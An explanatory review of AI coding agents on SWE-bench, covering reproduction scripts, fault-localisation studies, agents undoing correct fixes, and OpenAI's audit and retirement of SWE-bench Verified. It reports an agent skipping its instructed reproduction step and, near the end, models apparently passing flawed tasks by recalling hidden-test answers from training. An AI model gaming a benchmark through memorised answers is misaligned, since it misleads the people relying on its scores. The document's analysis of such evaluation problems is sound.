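Before a fix is attempted, running a script that reproduces the bug confirms the problem and may produce an error message that points to the cause. Running it again after the fix can show that the problem is gone, but a pass is weak evidence unless the same script failed on the original code.

SWE-agent's instructions told the model to reproduce the bug first, but in the Requests run the model wrote its reproduction script only after editing the library, and it never checked that the script failed on the old code. The script would have printed "Script completed successfully, no errors" even after a 404 response, so only the status code was evidence that the fix worked.

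In another run that Yang and colleagues recorded, the agent followed the instructions. The task concerned Pylint, which checks Python code and can warn about comments marked with chosen tags. Pylint ignored tags made only of punctuation, such as "???". The agent wrote a file with two tags, confirmed that Pylint reported only one, changed the code and confirmed that Pylint now reported both. The patch passed the hidden tests, but its rule for where a tag ends differs from the developers' rule and could give different results on untested text.

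Many of the tests that Agentless generated were wrong. For 213 of the 300 Lite tasks, it produced a test that printed "Issue reproduced". When Xia and colleagues applied the reference patches, which are the developers' own fixes, only 94 of those tests printed "Issue resolved". One reason is that an issue may describe the wrong behaviour without specifying exactly what the right behaviour is.

Even so, these tests helped Agentless choose patches:

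| Method of choosing among the 40 patches | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 77 |
| Existing tests, then vote | 81 |
| Existing tests and reproduction test, then vote | 96 |

A bad test does little harm if it rejects every patch, because Agentless then ignores it. It does harm when it rejects the good patches and accepts a bad one. An agent that relies on its own script has no rule for ignoring a faulty test, so it may keep changing a correct patch to make the test pass.

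*LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing* (Meng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examined bug reproduction on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers built an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saved its final reproduction script for each task, and ran the script before and after applying the reference patch. The output changed for 384 scripts, or 77%. The share was 80% when the issue contained a complete example that triggered the bug, and 64% when it gave too little information to reproduce the problem. These figures probably overstate how often the scripts reproduced the bug, since output can change for unrelated reasons.

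Tasks were not much easier to resolve when the issue explained well how to reproduce the bug. Meng and colleagues compared 181 tasks that all six leading systems resolved with 96 that none resolved. A language model rated each issue's explanation of how to reproduce the bug from 0 to 3, and the averages were almost identical, at 2.02 for the resolved tasks and 2.01 for the unresolved ones. The groups differed much more in how far the issue described a solution, averaging 1.28 and 0.66 on a scale that also ran up to 3.

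An earlier version of the study covered seven systems on SWE-bench Lite. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports its finding that reproducing a fault can mislead a model when the issue is already clear, by drawing attention away from the description. Xia and colleagues also found that the agents they examined did worse than their average on issues with runnable examples, while Agentless did not. Issues with examples may be harder in other ways, so this does not show that reproducing the fault caused the failures.

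### Who submits, and why simple loops spread

By 18 September 2025, the Lite leaderboard had 79 entries and the Verified leaderboard had 133, according to Martinez and Franch. Companies working alone submitted 74 of the Verified entries, and universities submitted 42. On Lite, the counts were 32 and 25. The best university entry on Verified resolved 67.6% of tasks, about nine percentage points below the best company entry. Of the entries from small companies, 45% were open source, compared with 32% of those from publicly traded companies, so outsiders often cannot check how a high-scoring system works.

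The six systems that Meng and colleagues studied resolved between 57% and 65% of Verified, and several were more elaborate than SWE-agent. W&B Programmer made five separate attempts at each task and used OpenAI's o1 to help choose among them. Emergent E1 had several agents propose patches and selected one. These systems let the model choose its own actions but, like Agentless, they produced several patches and chose between them.

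Simple loops later became common alongside them. Martinez and Franch found many lower-scoring Verified entries from August 2025, most of which tested mini-SWE-agent with different models. The SWE-bench website now shows the "Bash Only" view of Verified by default (Bash is a widely used shell). In this view, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that models can be compared without any of them having a better scaffold. mini-SWE-agent therefore has many entries partly because it is used as a standard test, and their number alone does not show that it is the best way to repair code.

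Simple loops are now practical because newer models use them much better:

| System | Model | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.6% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 | – | 66.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 74% |

The mini-SWE-agent result comes from the project's README, its introductory file. With the same model, Agentless clearly beat SWE-agent in 2024, and it cost less than a third as much per task on SWE-bench Lite. Xia and colleagues had argued that models of the time misused tools, chose poor actions and could not recover from early mistakes. SWE-agent's own records support this argument. GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in 52% of its runs on the full SWE-bench, and after one failure its chance of eventually completing the edit fell from 90.5% to 57.2%.

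A stronger model can correct such mistakes and change its plan when a test fails, which a fixed pipeline does not allow. But the table does not compare Agentless with a simple loop using the same recent model. SWE-agent also changed over the period, and the version that ran GPT-5 used a few general tools for viewing files, replacing text and running shell commands.

Pipelines remain useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains and evaluates a language model with a simplified version of Agentless. The pipeline handles the planning and tools, so training can focus on writing the patch.

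### Failing after reaching the right code

An agent often reaches the faulty code but fails to repair it. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 248 failed SWE-agent runs on Lite. In 52%, the agent edited a reasonable part of the code, but its solution was wrong or too narrow. Another 23% ended in a series of failed edits.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined the question on a much larger scale, with 16,758 trajectories from seven models and three scaffolds. They compared the files an agent opened, the functions it read and the functions it edited with those in the reference patch. For editing, they calculated:

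edit recall = reference functions that the agent edited / all functions that the reference patch changes

If the reference patch changes two functions and the agent edits one of them, edit recall is 0.5. They calculated recall for opening files and reading functions in the same way, and assigned each failed run to the first stage at which recall was below 0.5. If no stage fell below that level, they counted the run as having reached the right code but produced a bad patch. These are the results for GPT-5 in SWE-agent, with PolyBench Verified as a second benchmark that covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript:

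| Where the run failed | SWE-bench Verified (163 runs) | PolyBench Verified (208 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened them but missed the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the right functions but edited elsewhere | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions, but the patch failed | 68.1% | 31.2% |

For the five stronger models, the last group made up 60 to 69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified in both SWE-agent and OpenHands, another widely used scaffold. On PolyBench, finding the right code was still the larger problem. Strong models therefore mostly fail after localisation on SWE-bench Verified, but this may not be true of other collections of bugs.

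The last group may also include correct patches. Kim and colleagues treated every patch that failed the hidden tests as incorrect, so a correct patch that the tests wrongly rejected would count as a failure to write good code. An agent could also fall into this group after editing only half of the functions in the reference patch.

They then sorted the 914 SWE-agent failures of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, using rules that compared the agent's edits with the reference patch. They call the largest category (40%) coherence collapse, in which an agent reaches the right code but abandons or damages its own progress. In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final patch. In another 97, it wrote something close to the reference patch and later overwrote it. In a further 33% of the failures, the agent edited the right place but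 got the logic wrong.

In five of the 97 runs, the agent at some point produced a patch identical to the reference patch. Kim and colleagues submitted those intermediate versions to the grader, and all five passed. So agents sometimes undo a correct fix, though these five cases are a small share of the failures.

Repeated unsuccessful edits were more common in longer runs, but the chance of overwriting a nearly correct patch did not depend on run length. Kim and colleagues propose saving a patch once it passes the existing tests and preventing later edits from damaging it. However, the original faulty code usually passes those tests too, so passing them does not show that the bug is fixed. A reproduction script that failed before the edit and passes after it would be better evidence, if it tests the behaviour the issue asks for.

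## Does telling an agent where the fault is help it repair?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a direct test of whether giving an agent the fault's location helps it repair the fault, and found almost no benefit across 16,248 repair attempts. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that when strong models fail on SWE-bench Verified, they have usually already reached the right code, so a list of suspicious locations should help them little. People who build localisation methods tend to expect more. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, argue in *NINJA* that accurate localisation can substantially raise the share of issues a system resolves.

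### Three methods that start from an issue

For SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues chose three methods that need only an issue:

- *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) turns the repository into a network of folders, files, classes and functions, which an agent searches by keyword or by following links such as imports and calls.
- *CoSIL* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the model pick likely files and then move from function to function along the calls between them, while a separate prompt rejects functions that look irrelevant.
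- *OrcaLoca* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's proposed searches in a queue, moves up those that it proposes repeatedly, and drops results that are far from the current suspects in the network of code.

The developers of all three reported that their locations led to more repairs. Yu and colleagues, for example, report a gain of 6.33 percentage points. But according to Shi and colleagues, all three teams had passed the locations to the Agentless pipeline, where the model cannot search any further. In *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) distinguish a "hard gate", which restricts what the repair stage can open, from a "soft handoff", which gives the agent suggestions but lets it look elsewhere. A missed location harms repair much more with a hard gate, so gains in a pipeline may not carry over to an agent.

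More accurate fault locations did not always produce more repairs, even in the Agentless pipeline. In one comparison on SWE-bench Lite, the first function suggested was correct for 48% of tasks with CoSIL and 25% with Agentless. Yet Agentless resolved 94 of the 300 tasks using CoSIL's locations and 96 using its own. Jiang and colleagues suspect that variations in the model service affected the result.

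### Eighteen comparisons

Shi and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent lists of suggested fault locations. They produced the lists with LocAgent, CoSIL and OrcaLoca for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and with AutoFL, SoapFL and FlexFL for the 854 bugs of Defects4J. They ran each method with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for a total of 18 settings. In each setting, the same model produced the locations and then wrote the patch. The repair prompt contained the method's complete list, but the agent could still read and edit any other code. Each model also attempted every task without a list.

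With the suggestions, pass@1 fell in 17 of the 18 settings, by as much as 4.45 points for Gemini with SoapFL. It rose only for Gemini with CoSIL, by 0.40 points.

Many tasks changed outcome, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. With LocAgent's suggestions, GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 16 tasks that it had failed without them, and failed 23 that it had resolved. Shi and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such an imbalance. In two of the 18 tests, both of which showed net losses, this probability was below the usual 5% threshold. But about one test in 18 would fall below it even if the suggestions had no effect, and neither loss remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

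The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from these methods, but only weak evidence that they do harm. Although 17 of the 18 comparisons were losses, each run without suggestions served as the baseline for three settings, so one lucky baseline would make three methods look harmful. Shi and colleagues also ran each task only once per setting, and some outcomes would have changed if they had run the same prompt again.

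### What the agents did with the suggestions

The agents rarely needed help to find the right file. Without suggestions, they opened at least one file that the reference patch changes in 88.6% to 99.4% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. With suggestions, the range was 87.1% to 99.6%, and the agents opened such a file sooner in every setting, by an average of 0.1 to 2 steps.

An agent that has opened the right file can still have thousands of lines to search. The Decoder's headline, *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, gives the main result of SWE-Explore, a benchmark that scores only the search for relevant code. More precise suggestions about where the fault is may therefore still help.

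But accurate suggestions were mostly for bugs that the agent could repair anyway. Without seeing AutoFL's suggestions, GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 79.2% of the Defects4J bugs for which the first suggestion was correct and 63.0% of those for which the list contained no correct method. Across the 18 settings, a correct first suggestion changed pass@1 by between −2.6 and +1.7 points. When the list contained no correct location, pass@1 fell in 16 settings, by up to 12.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna with OrcaLoca.

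Agents usually began with the suggested files even when all of them were wrong, and models differed in how well they recovered. On Defects4J, DeepSeek later reached a correct file in 88% to 95% of the runs that began with a wrong suggested file, while Gemini did so in 35% to 49%. In one run on the bug Mockito-15, the agent recovered from a wrong suggestion by following the calls to where the program assigned the value.

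Producing the suggestions also usually took more tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, than the suggestions saved. The repair stage used fewer tokens in 16 of the 18 settings, but the total including localisation rose in 13. GPT-5.6 Luna used about 139,000 tokens per Verified task on its own. With OrcaLoca's suggestions it used 130,000, but producing them brought the total to 319,000. The clearest saving was for DeepSeek with LocAgent, where the total fell from 1.50 million to 1.26 million. Shi and colleagues propose calling a localisation method only when an issue contains few clues or an agent is struggling to find the code.

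### Supplying the true location and the cause

To see how much perfect localisation could help, Shi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Luna the names of the functions and classes that the reference patch changes. In other runs, they gave it a description of the bug's cause, either alone or with the names. A second agent wrote these descriptions after reading the issue, the faulty code and the reference patch, and was told not to say where or how to fix the bug.

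They also tested a version of SWE-bench Verified after an agent rewrote each issue to remove clues about the fault's location. They then used SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images, and 221 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, whose reference patches change 3.85 files on average, compared with 1.25 in Verified. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Tasks | No help | True location | Cause | Both |
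|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, original issues | 73.4% | +2.8 | +4.4 | +6.6 |
| Verified, location clues removed | 68.4% | +4.6 | +7.0 | +13.0 |
| Multimodal | 33.3% | +1.9 | +6.7 | +8.8 |
| Pro, 221 bugs | 50.2% | +3.6 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

Even when agents were given the true fault location, they resolved only 14 more of the 500 tasks with the original issues. The location helped more when the issue contained fewer clues, which fits the finding that agents can usually work out where to look from the issue. It also cut the tokens used for repair by 14% to 39%, although a real method would have to use tokens to find the location.

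Small differences between these figures may not be meaningful. With both kinds of help, the agent resolved 81.4% of the tasks with rewritten issues and 80.0% of those with the original issues, even though the rewriting removed information, which should not make a task easier. The difference of seven tasks may be chance, or the rewriting may have made some issues clearer, since the agent that rewrote them could see the reference patch.

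Descriptions of the cause may have helped more because they gave away part of the fix. For the Requests bug, such a description might read "the library converts bytes to text without decoding them". This names no file and contains no instruction, but a programmer can infer from it that the bytes should be decoded. Where the issue left several behaviours possible, a writer who has seen the reference patch also knows which one the developers chose, and the hidden tests check for that behaviour.

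Some of this help is legitimate, because a correct diagnosis from any source would narrow down the fix. But a tool has to diagnose the fault without the reference patch and will sometimes be wrong, so the gains of 4.4 and 7.0 points are better read as an estimate of what a perfect diagnosis could add. On the Pro bugs, giving the agent the cause as well as the true location was no better than giving it the location alone, so the descriptions did not always reveal a working fix.

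### SHERLOC's opposite result

In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested diagnoses made without the reference patch and reported an average gain of 5.95 points on SWE-bench Verified. Their system lets a model view files, search the code, list the repository's contents and follow imports for up to 20 turns. It then returns line ranges, each with a short report called a finding. Each finding covers why the location matters, the root cause, a "solution idea", dependencies and effects on tests. For the Requests bug, the solution idea was to replace `builtin_str` with proper decoding, such as `to_native_string`, which the developers used in their own fix.

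SHERLOC's average gain was 4.39 points when the agent received every finding. The 5.95-point figure is higher because, for each combination of model and scaffold, Tamoyan and colleagues took the better of this result and a filtered one. For the filtered result, GPT-5.2 compared each finding with the reference patch and graded it out of 5. Where the grade was below 4, the researchers counted the agent's result without SHERLOC instead. A user repairing a new bug has no reference patch, so they couldn't apply this filter or expect the 5.95-point gain.

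That average covers large gains for some models and losses for another. These are the shares of Verified tasks resolved, with every finding included:

| Repair model | SWE-agent alone | SWE-agent with SHERLOC | OpenHands alone | OpenHands with SHERLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 53.2% | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 54.0% | 49.4% | 53.0% |
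| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

Five of the gains were statistically significant after correction, all for the three weakest models. MiniMax's loss in OpenHands was also significant. The two studies largely agree on strong models. GPT-5.6 Luna, which resolved 73.4% of the same tasks unaided in Shi and colleagues' experiment, is close to MiniMax in strength, and neither model benefited from the suggestions it received.

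Weakness alone does not explain the gains, because Gemini repaired only about 42% of the Defects4J bugs unaided and none of the three methods helped it. A more likely explanation is that much of SHERLOC's benefit comes from having a stronger model do part of the work. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, each model received locations it had found itself using a localisation method. SHERLOC's findings came from Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model several times the size of Qwen3-Coder-30B. When Tamoyan and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter model to write the findings instead, Qwen3-Coder-30B no longer benefited. Its score fell from 44.7% to 43.8% in SWE-agent and from 49.4% to 42.2% in OpenHands. Qwen3-Coder-Next still gained, but by less than before.

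The text of the findings may also matter, since the methods that Shi and colleagues tested supplied only locations. Tamoyan and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B shortened findings in SWE-agent. The model resolved 54.0% of tasks with the full findings, 51.2% when the text was cut to the solution idea, and 50.8% when it was cut to the explanation of the location and root cause. Every version also included the line ranges, and they did not test line ranges alone, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from the diagnosis and how much from the location.

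For Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, findings graded 4 or higher raised the share of tasks resolved from 74.8% to 80.4%, while lower-graded findings reduced it from 38.5% to 31.3%. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall score barely changed. The lower-graded findings were also on the harder tasks, where the agent most needed help.

To test how much findings could help at most, GPT-5.2 wrote them with access to the reference patch. With these findings, Qwen3-Coder-30B running in SWE-agent resolved 76.0% of tasks, 22 percentage points more than with SHERLOC's own findings. Some of that difference comes from correct diagnoses, and some probably comes from parts of the fix leaking into the findings. The causes that Shi and colleagues supplied have the same ambiguity.

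Telling an agent where the fault is may help more in unfamiliar code, such as a company's private repository, than it did in either study. SWE-bench draws on famous Python libraries, and models know their layout. When Tamoyan and colleagues took away SHERLOC's tools and its list of files and hid the file paths in the issues, the model's first guess still covered 58% of the correct files on average, compared with 81% for the full system.

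### One reference patch as the answer key

All these judgements of "correct" and "wrong" locations depend on the reference patch. Al Awad and Ivanov call the files it changes a "historical resolution footprint", a record of what the developers edited, which may include more than the code that caused the bug. Fang and colleagues point out that the patch may also leave out code an agent has to read to understand the problem.

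Some reference patches only insert new lines, so there is no existing faulty line to find. Shi and colleagues counted these patches and found that they make up 20.0% of SWE-bench Verified and 28.8% of Defects4J. If a function lacks a check for empty input, for example, the check could be added at any of several nearby lines. Scoring by whole method instead of by line avoids some of this problem, but 8.2% of the fixes in Verified and 3.2% of those in Defects4J change nothing inside an existing method. For insertions, Ugare and Chandra treat the point where the developers added the code as the fault's location and accept any predicted range that includes it.

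A bug can also have several good fixes in different places. In the Requests task, SWE-agent's successful patch inserted a check above the line the developers changed. A strict line-by-line comparison would count the agent's location as wrong.

Successful patches for the same bug often change different parts of the code. Shi and colleagues examined every case where the same model produced at least two successful patches for the same bug, with different suggestions or none. The patches changed different lines of the original code in 39.3% of cases on Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J, and different files in 11.6% and 9.9%, respectively. Some of these patches may have been wrongly graded as successful.

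The researchers also read 40 runs in which none of the suggested locations matched the reference patch. In 23 of them, the agent made its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of those patches passed the tests. Either the suggested code was another workable place for the fix, or the tests missed a bad patch.

### Crash sites and root causes

Some of those alternatives may treat only a symptom. Suppose a program reads a length from a file without checking it, and later crashes when another function copies that many bytes. A patch could stop the crash by checking the length just before the copy, but the bad length would still reach every other function that uses it, and an attacker might exploit one of those.

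The 2026 benchmark *FaultLoc* scores the agent's diagnosis directly, because a patch at the crash site can pass functional tests without removing the root cause. It contains 900 real vulnerabilities from widely used open-source projects. The agent receives a bug report and an input that triggers the vulnerability, and has to name the code responsible. The strongest agents achieved only 40% overlap with the lines in the answer key and often named the wrong file.

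*FaultLoc* takes its answers from the developers' patches, so it has the same weakness as other localisation benchmarks. Successful patches in Shi and colleagues' study often changed different lines from the developers' patches, so some of the locations that don't match the developers' may be equally good places for a fix. Those patches seldom changed different files, so this is less likely to explain the wrong files. Developers under pressure to close a security hole may also patch the crash site themselves rather than the root cause, and the benchmark would then mark the root cause as wrong.

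## SWE-bench Verified: a human-checked benchmark and its retirement

Most of the repair scores above come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released in August 2024. OpenAI had been using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and had found tasks that looked almost impossible. For example, the test for the scikit-learn task expects the exact wording of a warning. Such tasks make models seem weaker than they are, so OpenAI worked with 93 developers experienced in Python to screen them out.

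### Three reviewers per task

OpenAI picked 1,699 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks at random. Three developers reviewed each one separately, after passing an entrance test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand. They did not have to be experts on the project in question, but they had time to get to know its code. For every task, they answered two questions:

1. Is the issue too vague to be a fair test?
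2. Would the fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions?

The annotators answered on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 meant a minor problem or none, and 2 and 3 meant a severe one. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other serious fault, such as tests that were easy to cheat.

One task that scored 0 on both questions concerns `kernS`, a SymPy function that turns text into a formula. According to the issue, `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test checks that the same text produces the right formula, so any patch that makes this work will pass.

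For each question, OpenAI used the most severe of the three answers, so a single reviewer could remove a task. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had issue descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, which left about 540. It kept as many as possible of those estimated to take more than an hour and filled the remaining places at random.

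OpenAI acknowledges that the rule probably removed some sound tasks. But a flaw could still get through if all three reviewers missed it. If each reviewer independently noticed half of the flaws, one in eight would get through. Unfair tests are easy to miss because a reviewer has to imagine correct solutions that differ from the developers' own.

The tasks that remained are mostly small, and nearly half come from Django. The reviewers expected about 91% of them to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. According to Brand and Denain, the reference patches change an average of five lines for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes and 50 lines for those estimated at one to four hours. The time estimates may be too low, since engineers working with the research organisation METR needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks.

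### From 33% to 97%

GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffold OpenAI tried, about twice its 16% on the full SWE-bench. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks with the same estimated difficulty, so the review seems to have removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

The table below lists the scores from that point on. They come from OpenAI, Brand and Denain, There's AI For That's tracking page *SWE-bench Verified*, R&D World (2026) and, for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

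| Date | Model | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified almost stopped rising in the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* had already reported the 80.9% score as a record in November 2025.

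These scores are not strictly comparable because developers used different scaffolds and sometimes left out tasks that would not run on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reached 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

A cleaner series comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard last updated on 1 September 2026, on which nearly all models run in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 leads it with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. The leaderboard also breaks the results down by the reviewers' time estimates. These are the figures for four OpenAI models, leaving out the three tasks with estimates above four hours:

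| Model | All tasks | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 89% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |

Tasks that would take a person longer were clearly harder for the first three models, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could produce GPT-5.6 Sol's result either by being good enough to handle every sound task or by having learned the answers.

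Results from different groups may not be comparable even when the groups use the same scaffold. GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 93.0% of the tasks in Vals AI's run and 73.4% in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, although both used mini-SWE-agent.

### The audit of February 2026

When scores levelled off at around 80%, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It ran o3, one of its 2025 models, 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The task counts in the table are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

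| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tests accept only a particular way of writing the fix ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check behaviour that the issue does not mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI's example of a task with a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the parts of a program. Python programmers can add notes showing the type of a piece of data, such as text or a number. In the issue, a user reports that pyreverse ignores these notes and asks for the types to appear in the diagram.

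The developers' fix included a new helper function, which they named `get_annotation`. Their test file begins by fetching that function by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`, but if no function has this name, Python stops at this line and never reaches the tests below it. An agent could therefore make pyreverse draw the diagram the user wanted and still fail, because it called its function something else or didn't need a new one.

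This is the same flaw as in the invented `leap_year` example. The filter that Jimenez and colleagues built to remove tasks with missing names should have removed this one, since the original code has no `get_annotation` either, but the task passed both the filter and the three reviewers.

The task sympy-18199 shows the other common flaw. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose powers leave a given remainder, such as a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 (3 is one answer, because 3 × 3 = 9). In the issue, a user reports that the function omits the answer 0 in cases where it is correct. In the user's example, the number's fifth power must leave the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. That remainder is 0, because 289 is 17 × 17, so 0 is a solution.

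The pull request behind the task fixed this problem and two others with the same function. One of the other fixes made the function work when the divisor is not a prime number, such as 15. The hidden tests cover all three fixes, but the agent receives only the issue about the missing 0. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the problem described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

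Both tasks can produce false rejects. Adding the other two issues to the SymPy problem statement would make that task fair. The Pylint task needs either a test that checks only the diagram or an issue that states the function's name.

### How much of the benchmark is flawed

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported instead that at least 59.4% of the tasks were flawed, which would be 297 tasks.

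The higher figure cannot be right for the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with, and tests that reject correct patches are one cause of that trouble. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, which would be very unlikely if most of them had tests like those for pylint-4551.

Some of those 362 tasks may still be flawed. A model that remembers the developers' fix can pass an unfair test every time, so o3's success doesn't prove that a test is fair. The selection was also unsuited to finding tests that are too weak, because a task would have looked solved if o3 always passed it with a wrong patch. The 82 tasks are therefore better read as a minimum, if the engineers judged them correctly.

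Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If the same share holds for all 85, about 30 tasks are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying that rate to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

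Part of the difference comes from how each team selected tasks. Brand and Denain's first group excluded a flawed task if any of five systems passed it, for instance by guessing a function's name. OpenAI kept a task in its sample if o3 failed it in enough of the 64 runs. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks had been flawed, that would have been about 48 tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is within Brand and Denain's range.

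The rest of the gap, from 9.7% to 16.4%, arises because OpenAI's engineers found flaws in a higher share of the tasks they checked. Brand and Denain were not more lenient. They deliberately judged strictly, and rejected one task because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference either, since tasks that all five leading systems had failed should, if anything, contain more flaws than tasks that o3 sometimes solved. Some of the difference may be due to the small number of tasks Brand and Denain checked, since 14 out of 40 is compatible with a true share of about 22% to 50%. The rest is most likely because six or more engineers, examining each task independently, noticed problems that a smaller review missed.

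OpenAI's count is the better supported of the two because its reviewers examined every task in the sample and had their findings checked. But the count still depends on judgement, especially about how much an agent should be able to infer from an issue. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%.

### Scores above the ceiling

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record in February 2026 was just below this, at 80.9%, which was consistent with models having solved nearly every solvable task. Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded 83.6% in April. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's run, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found to be flawed.

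One possible reason is that many of these tasks are unfair but still solvable. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible". A model might arrive at the name `get_annotation` by following Pylint's naming conventions, or extend `nthroot_mod` to other divisors without being asked. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

Another possible reason is that models already know what the hidden tests require. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some fixes or problem statements from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 tasks add 6.2 percentage points to a score, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

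It is hard to separate memory from skill in the rise from 81% to 97%, because the models with higher scores were also much better at programming. Many of their additional successes may have been on sound tasks. But at least 13 of those 97 points come from flawed tasks, which a model can pass only by meeting a requirement that the issue does not state. A model that guesses the developers' preferred function name is no more useful to a user than one that picks another good name.

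Small differences near the top are therefore very weak evidence of which model is better at repair. The three leading models on Vals AI's list resolved 485, 482 and 481 tasks, so one lucky guess about a name, or one remembered fix, would account for a quarter of the gap between first and third place.

### Who still reports it

OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It argued that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead but later withdrew that recommendation.

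The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better. Anthropic held the record at the time. But the audit also counted against OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, and anyone can compare the issues for pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 with their tests.

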